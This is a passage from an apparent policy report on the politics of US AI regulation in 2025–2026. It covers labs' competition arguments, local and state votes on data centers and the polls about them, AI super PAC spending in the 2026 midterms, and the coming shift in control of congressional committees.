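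The reasoning is coherent because a careful lab that stopped alone would lose customers and researchers to its rivals. Each lab might therefore prefer that everyone slow down, but still prefer racing to stopping alone. Similarly, a factory owner can support a pollution law without first installing filters that competitors do not have to buy.

But every lab can make this argument about the others, and they can't all be more responsible than the rest. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and started another frontier lab, which added to the competitive pressure they now cite. Marks also named commercial incentives first. Competition may explain why a researcher stays in a very well-paid job, but the people who bear the risk don't receive that pay.

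Individual employees have a better excuse than companies, since a lab can usually replace one researcher, though it could not easily replace a thousand. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, and other contractors took over the work. The episode shows that staff acting together can change what their employer does, but a rival may do the work anyway.

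For a legislator, the competition argument is mainly a reason to legislate, because only a government can bind all the companies in its territory at once. Legislators can also use it to test the companies' sincerity, since a lab that feels trapped in a race should welcome a binding rule that covers its rivals. OpenAI's record is mixed, since it opposed SB 1047 and mandatory approval before release but supported the Senate talks on catastrophic risk after the breach. Kokotajlo noted that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed pacing the frontier but that none had yet meaningfully done it.

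### The suspicion that companies want rules for their own benefit

Critics of the labs often suspect that the companies ask for regulation because it would protect them. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971, writing that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. A license that requires months of expensive testing costs OpenAI a little but might keep a new competitor out of the market. When Altman proposed licensing in 2023, many startup founders and developers of open models saw the proposal as self-protection.

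Blumenthal voiced a different suspicion at the 2024 hearing. He complained that technology companies always favor regulation, "just not that regulation". On this view, they support rules in general to look responsible and then fight each actual bill. At least in 2024 and 2025, this explanation fits OpenAI better than Stigler's, because a company that hoped to entrench itself would lobby for a licensing bill, and OpenAI spent those years resisting stricter rules.

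*Pacing the Frontier* is harder to judge because its signers left the tools undefined. If governments froze the number of companies allowed to train the largest models, the freeze would entrench the signers' employers as leaders. If governments instead capped how capable any model could be, those employers would have to wait at the cap while others caught up.

Companies can also have selfish reasons for wanting rules other than shutting out rivals. Nolan reported that in the two months before the statement, the Trump administration had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models, with few published rules. A company in that position might well prefer a law it could plan around.

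Kokotajlo proposed a test for telling real restraint from regulatory capture. If the labs are pacing themselves, their progress toward automated research will slow relative to its past trend. This is a good test because the companies would have to give something up to pass it. The labs hold most of the data that outsiders would need to apply it, so the test depends on his first recommendation.

A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Toner and Bengio, who do not sell frontier models, have asked for many of the same safeguards as people who do. Independent experts have interests too. Hobbhahn recommended outside evaluations throughout a model's development, which would presumably mean more work for evaluators like Apollo. Lawmakers can account for these interests by examining the details of a proposal, such as who pays the evaluator and whether a small company could afford to comply.

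### How much attention Congress has paid

Congress appears to have held more hearings on AI than the journalist Eric Michael Garcia suggested after Coxon's resignation, when he complained of "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatens national security, privacy and employment. In the first half of a single year, apparently 2025, at least eight congressional committees held hearings on AI, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*. Their subjects included trade secrets, the Defense Department, schools, deepfakes and electricity. By that October, almost every committee was active on AI, according to BGR Group, a lobbying firm.

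Garcia was closer to the truth about hearings on what the labs intend to build. The bar association's list of topics includes neither the automation of AI research nor the loss of human control. Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise pointed out that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings on its calendar for the four months after Coxon's posts.

Counts of bills have the same limitation, and they also depend heavily on who is counting. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found 181 federal bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before. The tally that the bar association cites has only 22 bills on the use of AI by mid-June. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, September 2026) put the number at "dozens", including bills to help the industry grow. These figures can't be joined into a trend because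 only the Stanford series applies a single method to more than one year. That series shows attention roughly doubling after ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford report also found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023.

In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026), Oz Amram graded the public statements of everyone who will sit in the next Congress. He counted 42 of 100 senators and 120 House members (about 28 percent of the House) who had taken catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Anthropic's model Claude assigned the first grades. Amram then checked nearly all the senators himself but was less thorough with the House, so the Senate figure is more reliable.

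It reflects only one moment in November 2026, and a politician can express concern without risking anything, especially after a week in which 100 million people saw Coxon's posts. Even if all 42 senators voted for the same bill, they would be nine short of a majority and 18 short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

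## Local votes on data centers

Data centers are the one part of frontier labs' plans that residents have formal power to refuse. A lab can train a new model without asking any town council, but nobody can build the data center that houses the computers without local permission. Data centers need land, a lot of electricity and often water, and in the United States local and state bodies have a say over all three.

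### Where the power to refuse lies

Local governments zone land for farming, housing, industry and other uses. A developer who wants to build a data center on farmland usually needs the council to rezone it, and the council has to hold a public hearing before it votes. The developer also needs a utility to connect the site to power, and in many states a utility commission must approve the contract or the rates. Tax breaks give officials a weaker kind of control. Most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and withdrawing the exemption doesn't block a project, but it may lead the developer to build elsewhere.

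Where the law allows, residents can also bypass the council by collecting signatures for a ballot measure. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tracks several kinds, including bans, caps on megawatts, referendums on a rezoning, rules that require a public vote on future projects, and advisory questions.

Because several bodies share this power, a refusal by one may not be final. In June 2025, supervisors in Pima County, Arizona, agreed to sell land near Tucson for a data center called Project Blue. Nondisclosure agreements kept the customer's name out of the debate until a local news site found Amazon Web Services named in a county memo. The developer wanted Tucson to annex the site so the project could use the city's water. After crowded and angry meetings, the city council unanimously refused in August. The developer then changed the design to use little water and kept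 the project outside the city limits. State regulators approved the project's power contract that December.

### Harwood, North Dakota

Harwood, a town of about 940 people ten miles from Fargo, had less time to debate an AI data center. In August 2025 the Texas company Applied Digital announced that it would break ground on one there the following month. Vitetta (2026), in *Data center, l'America vota contro i colossi tecnologici*, puts the investment at $3 billion, or about $3.2 million per resident. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the city council rezoned 320 acres from agricultural to light industrial use in September.

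Residents objected on grounds of noise, water, air quality, electricity bills, traffic and the loss of the town's character. Some also objected to how the city had handled the deal. The company had set a groundbreaking date before the council voted, so the important talks must have happened before most people knew of the project.

A residents' group, Voices of Harwood, backed a city charter amendment to make such negotiations more transparent, according to KFGO's *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent* (2026). Before approving another large industrial project, the city would have needed an independent review of the technical information, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence. It would also have had to publish more about the project.

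Harwood rejected the amendment by 325 votes to 105 on November 3, 2026. The amendment's backers said a campaign against it had played a major role in the defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

National coverage treated the result as an endorsement. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, introduced Harwood as the one town that had voted in favor of data centers. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the amendment, disputed that reading, and he seems to be right. The amendment did not apply to the Applied Digital site, where construction was well under way, and only the council ever voted on that project. Residents could have opposed the data center but voted no because the review would also burden other factories, or supported it but voted yes to get more information next time.

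### The votes of November 3, 2026

CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states that day, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them and won only in Harwood. Fortune counted 45 measures but also found only one that the industry won, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026).

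According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes and Illinois held seven. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans. Four others banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 homes. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Nevada voters rejected a proposal to allow data centers in the Eldorado Valley.

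Opponents had to vote yes in Ohio and no in Nevada, so these results can't be explained by people's habit of sometimes voting no on whatever they don't understand. The 40 to 1 record exaggerates how hostile the country is. A measure reaches the ballot because residents organized for it or a council felt pressure to ask, so most of the places that voted already had strong opposition. The United States also has more than 19,000 municipalities, so a developer that Piqua turns away has many others to try. Some of the Illinois and New Jersey questions were only advisory.

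The votes do show that people act on this issue, which is unusual for AI policy. When Verasight asked 1,000 adults in May 2026 what they would consider doing about a proposed data center in their community, 40 percent said they would sign a petition against it and 20 percent said they would attend a protest (Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026)). Fewer than 10 percent would contact an official or speak at a meeting in favor. People say they would do more than they actually do. But Kingdon found that officials rely on signals like these, and nearly all the signals they would get about data centers would oppose them.

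### State moratoriums

Maine nearly enacted the first statewide moratorium on data centers in spring 2026. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause on facilities larger than 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill after lawmakers declined to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The state did end its tax incentives for data centers.

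New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data center permits in June (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order pausing new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts. The pause lasts up to a year, and the state cited concerns about the environment and the power grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). By then lawmakers in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict data center construction.

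AI advocates feared that New York's action would embolden Democrats in other states (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). The next governor to act was a Republican, Greg Abbott of Texas, who in August ordered a pause that could delay about 300 large data centers but left out many other projects (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). In September he extended the pause to environmental permits, the latest in a series of steps before the November election (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

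The Texas pause may have stopped less than Abbott's announcements suggested. Two watchdog groups found 35 permitting actions by state regulators in the weeks after his order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental agency replied that it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*).

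### Why the polls differ

*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported Gallup's finding that 71 percent of Americans oppose a data center in their area. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had found only 49 percent opposed. Gallup published its results in May, two months after Annenberg's interviews ended, but it did its interviews in March, while Annenberg's were still going on. The difference therefore doesn't show that opinion shifted between the two surveys.

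The table also includes Annenberg's second survey, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), and a University of Virginia center's poll of more than 3,200 adults, reported in *Data Center Opinion Project* (National Security Institute, 2026).

| Poll, 2026 | Question mentions AI | Middle option | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Favor |
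|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb. 17 – March 20 | No | "Neither" (30%) | 49% | 31% | 21% |
| Jones (Gallup), March 2–18 | Yes | None | 71% | 48% | 27% |
| National Security Institute, June | Yes | "No opinion" | 65% | 45% | Under 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16 – July 19 | No | "Neither" (25%) | 61% | 44% | 14% |

Most of the gap between the Gallup and Annenberg results comes from the answer options. Gallup offered two answers in favor of a data center and two against, while Annenberg also let people choose neither, and 30 percent did. Among those who took a side, 70 percent were opposed in Annenberg's first survey and 72 percent in Gallup's.

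Making people without a real view choose a side doesn't explain why so many more of Gallup's respondents were strongly opposed, because such people would mostly pick "somewhat". Gallup's question described the data center as supporting AI technology, which could have strengthened opposition, but the share of strong opponents was almost the same in two early-summer polls, one by the National Security Institute that mentioned AI and one by Annenberg that did not. A likelier cause is that Gallup runs this series by telephone, since people tend to give more extreme answers aloud than on a screen.

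Opinion shifted later in the year. Annenberg's figure rose 12 points between its two surveys, and the center's topline report shows a change about as large among the 1,241 people who answered both. Lawmakers who quote "seven in ten" or "half" are describing nearly the same public in March, but "half" was out of date by the summer.

Some polls found milder views. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, a Harvard study from the Salata Institute, measured support on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). A nearby data center scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a warehouse and 0.37 for a petrochemical plant. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* reported a POLITICO poll in which a majority backed building data centers in the United States. The question was about the country rather than the respondent's own area, and it is easier to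 support a data center in another state.

### What a "no" refuses

Opponents give mostly local reasons. When Gallup asked them in April to explain in their own words, half mentioned resources such as water and energy, 22 percent mentioned quality of life, and about one in five mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. AI itself came up less often. According to Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them*, 14 percent had negative views of AI, 13 percent had specific concerns such as privacy or misuse, and 12 percent worried about jobs. One person could give several reasons, so between 14 and 39 percent mentioned AI at all. None of the reported categories was superintelligence or loss of control.

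Objectors at a hearing have an incentive to talk about water even if they care more about AI. A zoning board has to justify a refusal in terms of land use, and a board that cited the risk of human extinction would probably lose in court. Opponents of cell towers faced a similar constraint. Since 1996, federal law has barred local governments from rejecting a tower over health fears about radio waves if the tower meets federal limits, so people with those fears learned to object to its appearance instead. But Gallup's respondents were not at a hearing and had no such incentive, and they still talked mostly about resources.

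Annenberg's results also suggest that opposition to data centers is largely separate from opinion on AI. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64 percent of nonusers and 60 percent of heavy users. Opposition to a local data center also rose 12 points over four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same, going from 42 to 39 percent.

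In an experiment at the University of Virginia, researchers asked each participant to evaluate a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other three facilities but that, with data centers, "they are passing judgment on the AI industry at large".

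Both findings could be right, because people can view an industry differently from its technology. A person may use a chatbot every day and still resent the companies behind it. E&E News reported that opinions on data centers shift noticeably when a question links them to President Trump. That fits this explanation, since the link changes nothing about the data centers themselves.

The National Security Institute's June survey also asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would persuade them to support one. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent wanted more than $1 million or would not accept any amount. People who would settle for $10,000 are treating the data center as a local nuisance they could be compensated for. Some of the 22 percent may object on principle. But someone who feared superintelligence could also sensibly take the money, because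 blocking one data center would hardly reduce that risk.

The evidence suggests that most of these votes are objections to having a data center nearby, that a fair number also reflect distrust of the AI industry, and that few are about superintelligence. A campaigner who counts them as a popular rejection of frontier AI is claiming too much. None of the measures Trapnell describes restricts what a company may train, and Conneaut's ban applies equally to a data center that stores family photos.

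The refusals can still slow frontier AI, whatever the voters meant by them. The institute estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in projects. That is only about a ninth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend, and a stalled project may still go ahead. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) argues that old power grids and delays in connecting to them are a far greater risk to the industry, and notes that developers and landowners are suing after local defeats.

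### The case for building

Supporters say that a data center pays a lot of tax and needs few services, since it adds no children to the schools. Their best example is Loudoun County, Virginia. As an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out, it is the richest county in the country and has the most data centers. The county has estimated that it receives $26 in tax revenue from data centers for every dollar it spends on services for them. Loudoun was already among the richest counties before most of its data centers arrived, because it is a suburb of Washington, but the tax they pay lets the county tax homeowners less.

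Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that the data center industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five localities with established data centers. The commission credited data centers with 74,000 jobs across the state, mostly from construction. A typical building needs up to about 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only about 50 once it is running. Gallup found that 55 percent of people who favored a local data center mentioned jobs and 13 percent mentioned tax revenue, so many supporters may be counting on jobs, the smaller of the two benefits.

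The National Security Institute calculates that paying every resident of a median-sized county $10,000 would cost $240 million. In a town as small as Harwood, the same payment would cost about $9.4 million, or 0.3 percent of the $3 billion investment. Developers could easily afford to share more of their gains with the smallest towns. But half of the people who were not in favor would want more than $10,000, and answers about hypothetical payments are unreliable.

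Supporters also appeal to the national interest, since local benefits would not persuade a town that is doing well without a data center. In August Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor", according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Daniel Castro, who now leads the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), made the point more carefully in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*. He said that "data centers are to AI what highways were to the automobile" and that a country can't lead in AI while opposing them.

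The comparison to the freeway revolts is a good one, but it also helps the other side, because it shows that a national program can survive many local refusals if it can build elsewhere. In 1959 San Francisco's supervisors canceled most of the freeways planned for their city after residents protested, and revolts in Boston and other cities followed. The interstate system still got built, and San Franciscans kept driving. In 1973 Congress responded by letting cities give up unwanted urban interstates and spend the money on public transit.

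### From local refusals to federal bills

Federal politicians have mostly taken up the complaint about electricity bills. Early in 2026 Trump announced a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", under which large technology companies would supply their own power so that residents' prices did not rise. The Rainey Center, a policy group, found that 56 percent of voters supported the pledge, 61 percent wanted Congress to make it binding, and only 15 percent thought a voluntary commitment was enough.

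Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a Ratepayer Protection Act to keep households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers require. The bill failed to pass, and data centers became an issue in the campaign in which he lost his seat.

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building AI data centers, arguing that democracy needed time to catch up with the technology. The following March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose one. Their proposal comes closest to using data centers to control the pace of AI. Most local objectors have not asked for a national moratorium, since residents who want to keep a data center out of their town do not necessarily want every other town to refuse one.

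Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans to combine several data center proposals into one "mega" bill for the Congress that meets in January. According to *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would cover electricity costs, water use and secrecy. Residents of Harwood and Tucson raised similar complaints. The part on secrecy matters most for consent, because people can't refuse a project they haven't heard about. The parts on electricity and water would make data centers easier to live near. If they work, more towns may approve data centers, and the labs would get their computing power sooner.

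## AI money and AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections

Elections are supposed to tie lawmakers to public opinion by letting voters pick candidates who agree with them and remove incumbents who don't. The fear of removal can make other lawmakers careful too, even on issues that voters rarely think about. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that members of Congress worry about what a future opponent could put in an ad. Such an attack works best when voters notice a harm, can trace it to government action, and can see their own representative's part in it.

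Data centers meet those conditions much better than superintelligence does. Voters can see the buildings and read their own electricity bills. Neither chamber of Congress had voted on whether companies may build superintelligence, so no incumbent had a vote on it to defend in November 2026.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted to regulate the industry and reward allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Public First launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Each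 network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

The table draws on Sledge and on Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
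| Largest fight | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Alex Bores |

People who run rival labs thus funded both sides of the argument over how strictly to regulate them. Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that gets one donor's money for lobbying can save other donors' money for campaigns. Meta funded separate super PACs that focused on state races.

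AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That is less than 1 percent of the $10.8 billion that the research firm AdImpact had projected for political advertising in the cycle. White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, reports a larger total of $250 million, which includes about $170 million from crypto. Crypto money paid for the most expensive loss, a $64 million attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

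The two AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Primaries are a sensible place to spend a small budget. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on average on which candidate people chose in general elections, where most people vote by party, but sometimes had an effect in primaries.

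Sledge instead attributes the retreat to the industry discovering how unpopular it had become. Both explanations may be partly right. Backing candidates in safe seats was always part of the crypto model, since it let a super PAC please future lawmakers and report a high success rate. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. But Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

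### What the ads talked about

Leading the Future's best-known ads against Bores were about his former job at Palantir, a data company that provides software to immigration agents. Bores left in 2019 and said he quit over that work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, helps lead the network that ran the ads, according to In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (2026). The ads' focus on Palantir suggests that the network did not expect Democratic voters to punish Bores for regulating AI.

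Democratic campaigns talked about technology more directly, though mainly about what it costs. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor with ads on "tech accountability". These were about a quarter of the total, but they included every toss-up for governor and 86 percent of Senate toss-ups. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) attributes such ads to 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones.

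The group's staff searched the captions of television and radio ads, along with Meta's and Google's ad libraries, for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". They did not list "artificial intelligence" among the search terms. One matching ad was enough to count a race, so a single ad about children's safety on social media could add a race to the total. The search missed streaming television, so the true number of races could be higher.

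In Alaska, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centers for rising bills. An ad in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout because an AI super PAC supported her. A few candidates warned of AI's dangers, but Tech Oversight found that the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption.

Estimates of spending on such ads vary widely. Tech Oversight cites $60 million, while Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers alone. Newsweek's figure is higher even though it covers a narrower subject, so at least one of the two is probably wrong.

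Tech Oversight argues that more than 130 campaigns would not have paid for this message unless their own polling had shown that it worked. That is decent evidence that voters liked hearing it. But promising to make technology companies pay for their electricity does not commit a candidate to any position on how capable AI models should be allowed to become.

### Alex Bores in New York

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins in November. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry's goals as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Bores's role in the RAISE Act made him the obvious target. The two networks spent $21.3 million on him by Sledge's count, or 42 percent of their primary spending.

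Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman who also campaigned on AI safety. People who wanted AI regulated had at least two candidates to choose from, so the result was not a vote against regulation. It is also hard to conclude that Leading the Future's spending decided the race, since Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side. We can't tell from the spending totals whether Bores lost a close race because of the attacks or would have lost anyway.

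Leading the Future may still have deterred other legislators, if that was its aim. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that sponsoring it could bring $8 million in attack ads during a later run for Congress, and can't be sure that Public First would spend $15 million in reply. But the industry replaced one advocate of AI safety with another and made the first one famous. Sledge thinks the primary may have forced the industry to keep a lower profile.

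### Darline Graham in South Carolina

Senator Lindsey Graham died in July 2026, and at President Trump's urging the governor appointed Graham's sister Darline, a political newcomer, to finish the term. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help her keep the seat, according to Stan. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that her total from pro-AI groups was more than three times that of any other candidate.

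Graham's Democratic opponent, the pediatrician Annie Andrews, ran ads that called her "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as caring more about promoting Trump's data center than about voters' living costs. Andrews won about 51 to 47 percent, with 86 percent of the expected vote counted (Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026)). Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points two years earlier.

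Alan Wilson, the Republican candidate for governor, ran in the same state on the same day as Graham. On early counts, her margin was about 10 points worse than his (Gioino, 2026, *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*). With Wilson's margin, she would have won by around six points instead of losing by about four. A bad year for Republicans would have hurt Wilson too, so something about Graham or her campaign lost the party the seat.

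The data center was only one possible reason. Many South Carolina Republicans resented what they saw as nepotism. Graham won her primary runoff against Representative Ralph Norman by less than five points, and some of Norman's supporters then organized a write-in campaign for him. In October CJ Westfall, a county party chairman who had criticized Graham's primary campaign, predicted that Wilson would win by 10 to 12 points and Graham by two to four. Both did worse than he predicted, but he foresaw most of the gap between them.

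The ads may still have mattered. Kalla and Broockman found an exception to their general result for candidates who take unusually unpopular positions, and support for data centers has become such a position. If the ads moved 2 percent of voters from Graham to Andrews, they would account for her whole margin of victory.

Graham's defeat is weaker evidence that AI money hurts the candidates who get it. Super PACs send money to allies at risk of losing, so a list of top recipients will contain many losers even if the money helps. Rouhandeh reads Graham's total as a sign that the industry is "desperate to maintain allies", not as a reward for unusual loyalty.

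### Did voters punish AI's supporters?

In September, Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The morning after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost so far were boosters, and that the members most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose.

That conclusion depends on how many House Republicans were boosters, and Newsweek reported only party averages. A random group of 15 House Republicans would include at least 13 boosters about 3 percent of the time if 60 percent of them were boosters, but about 40 percent of the time if 80 percent were. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, so boosters were probably common among Republicans.

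Party is the larger problem because most Republicans favor data centers. When voters remove Republicans, they will also remove supporters of data centers, even if none of those voters has AI in mind. The president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm since the Second World War, and Trump was unpopular. In late October, the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a poll of 3,915 likely voters, found Democrats leading the House vote by 53 to 44 percent and Trump's approval at 38 percent.

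A fair test would compare Republicans with one another in similar districts. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues made a similar comparison after Democrats lost the House in 2010. They found that Democrats who had voted for President Obama's health care law did worse than comparable Democrats who had voted against it, and estimated that the law may have cost the party its majority. A study of AI would be harder because no similar vote divides House Republicans. Nearly all of them voted for the budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws.

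One result within the Democratic Party fits the punishment theory better. According to In These Times, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, a Democrat friendly to the technology industry, lost to a progressive challenger in a race that Punchbowl News called an "AI proxy battle". A national swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat. But this is only one race, and organizers who campaigned against the industry wrote the In These Times article.

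Stan reports that in Fortune's tally of the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Republicans who wanted stronger safeguards were apparently losing too.

### What voters said moved them

Post-election polls seem to disagree about whether AI mattered. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based its headline on exit polls of this kind. But Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, that when his firm surveyed voters after the election, AI was "the bottom option at one percent" among the things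 that drove their votes.

The two results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the main reason. Many of those who worried about data centers would have named the cost of living. The pollster Alex Lundry, who reviewed three Election Day surveys, interprets them this way. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) calls the midterms "an affordability election" in which data centers were "the part of it voters could see".

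Other surveys support him. In the Associated Press's voter poll, about half of voters said the cost of living and government corruption were crucial to their choice for Congress, and about four in ten said they were voting to oppose Trump (EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026)). CBS News (2026) reported that voters who thought the economy was bad, or whose finances had worsened since 2024, backed Democrats.

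Opposition to data centers also did little to pull voters away from their party. Most people who opposed a local data center voted Democratic, but most Republicans opposed one too and still voted Republican. Democrats may have led among opponents partly because Democrats dislike data centers more. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But in Texas, Republicans lost the office even though their governor had paused data center approvals in August.

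Candidates had reason to think that supporting data centers had become a liability. In January, respondents to the POLITICO Poll were slightly more likely to support a candidate who favored building data centers, but by October they were more likely to oppose one. The share who opposed a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28 to 50 percent over the same period. People are poor judges of what would change their vote, but politicians read such polls and can drop a position without proof that it loses votes.

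Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on now that they had won. Respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the same Newsweek event that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control" and weren't angry about anything specific AI had done.

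### Control of Congress in 2027

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. They will take over in January 2027. Republicans had held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so Democrats needed a net gain of four. South Carolina was one of the seats they gained (Silverman and Frank, 2026, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*).

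The majority party chairs every committee, and its members usually choose the chairs by seniority. By that rule, Maria Cantwell is in line to replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mark Warner is in line to chair the Intelligence Committee. In the House, Brett Guthrie will give up the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, where he launched the moratorium on state AI laws. Frank Pallone of New Jersey has been the committee's senior Democrat.

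Cantwell helped defeat the moratorium, so a bill that overrides state laws and puts nothing in their place is unlikely to get through her committee. The change is also a setback for people who want strict rules for labs, because Josh Hawley, who ran the Senate's main inquiry into OpenAI, will lose his chairmanship along with every other Republican chair.

New committee chairs will be able to press harder for evidence. Sam Altman could decline Hawley's invitation in September, but a committee can subpoena a witness who refuses to come. An In These Times article by organizers calls for Democrats to use those powers to question AI executives about safety breaches, surveillance and jobs.

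Passing a law will be harder than holding a hearing. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. The new members' promises are also mostly about electricity bills, tax breaks and corruption. Industry money will have some influence on the new majority too. Pro-AI groups spent $11 million on Democrats, including more than $1 million for Representative Ritchie Torres of New York, according to Rouhandeh, and Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

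## Federal bills to ban superintelligence or license frontier models

The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 can choose between two kinds of proposal for frontier AI. One would ban superintelligence. The other would let labs keep building more capable models but require outside testing and allow federal officials to stop dangerous models. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast could want either.

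### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

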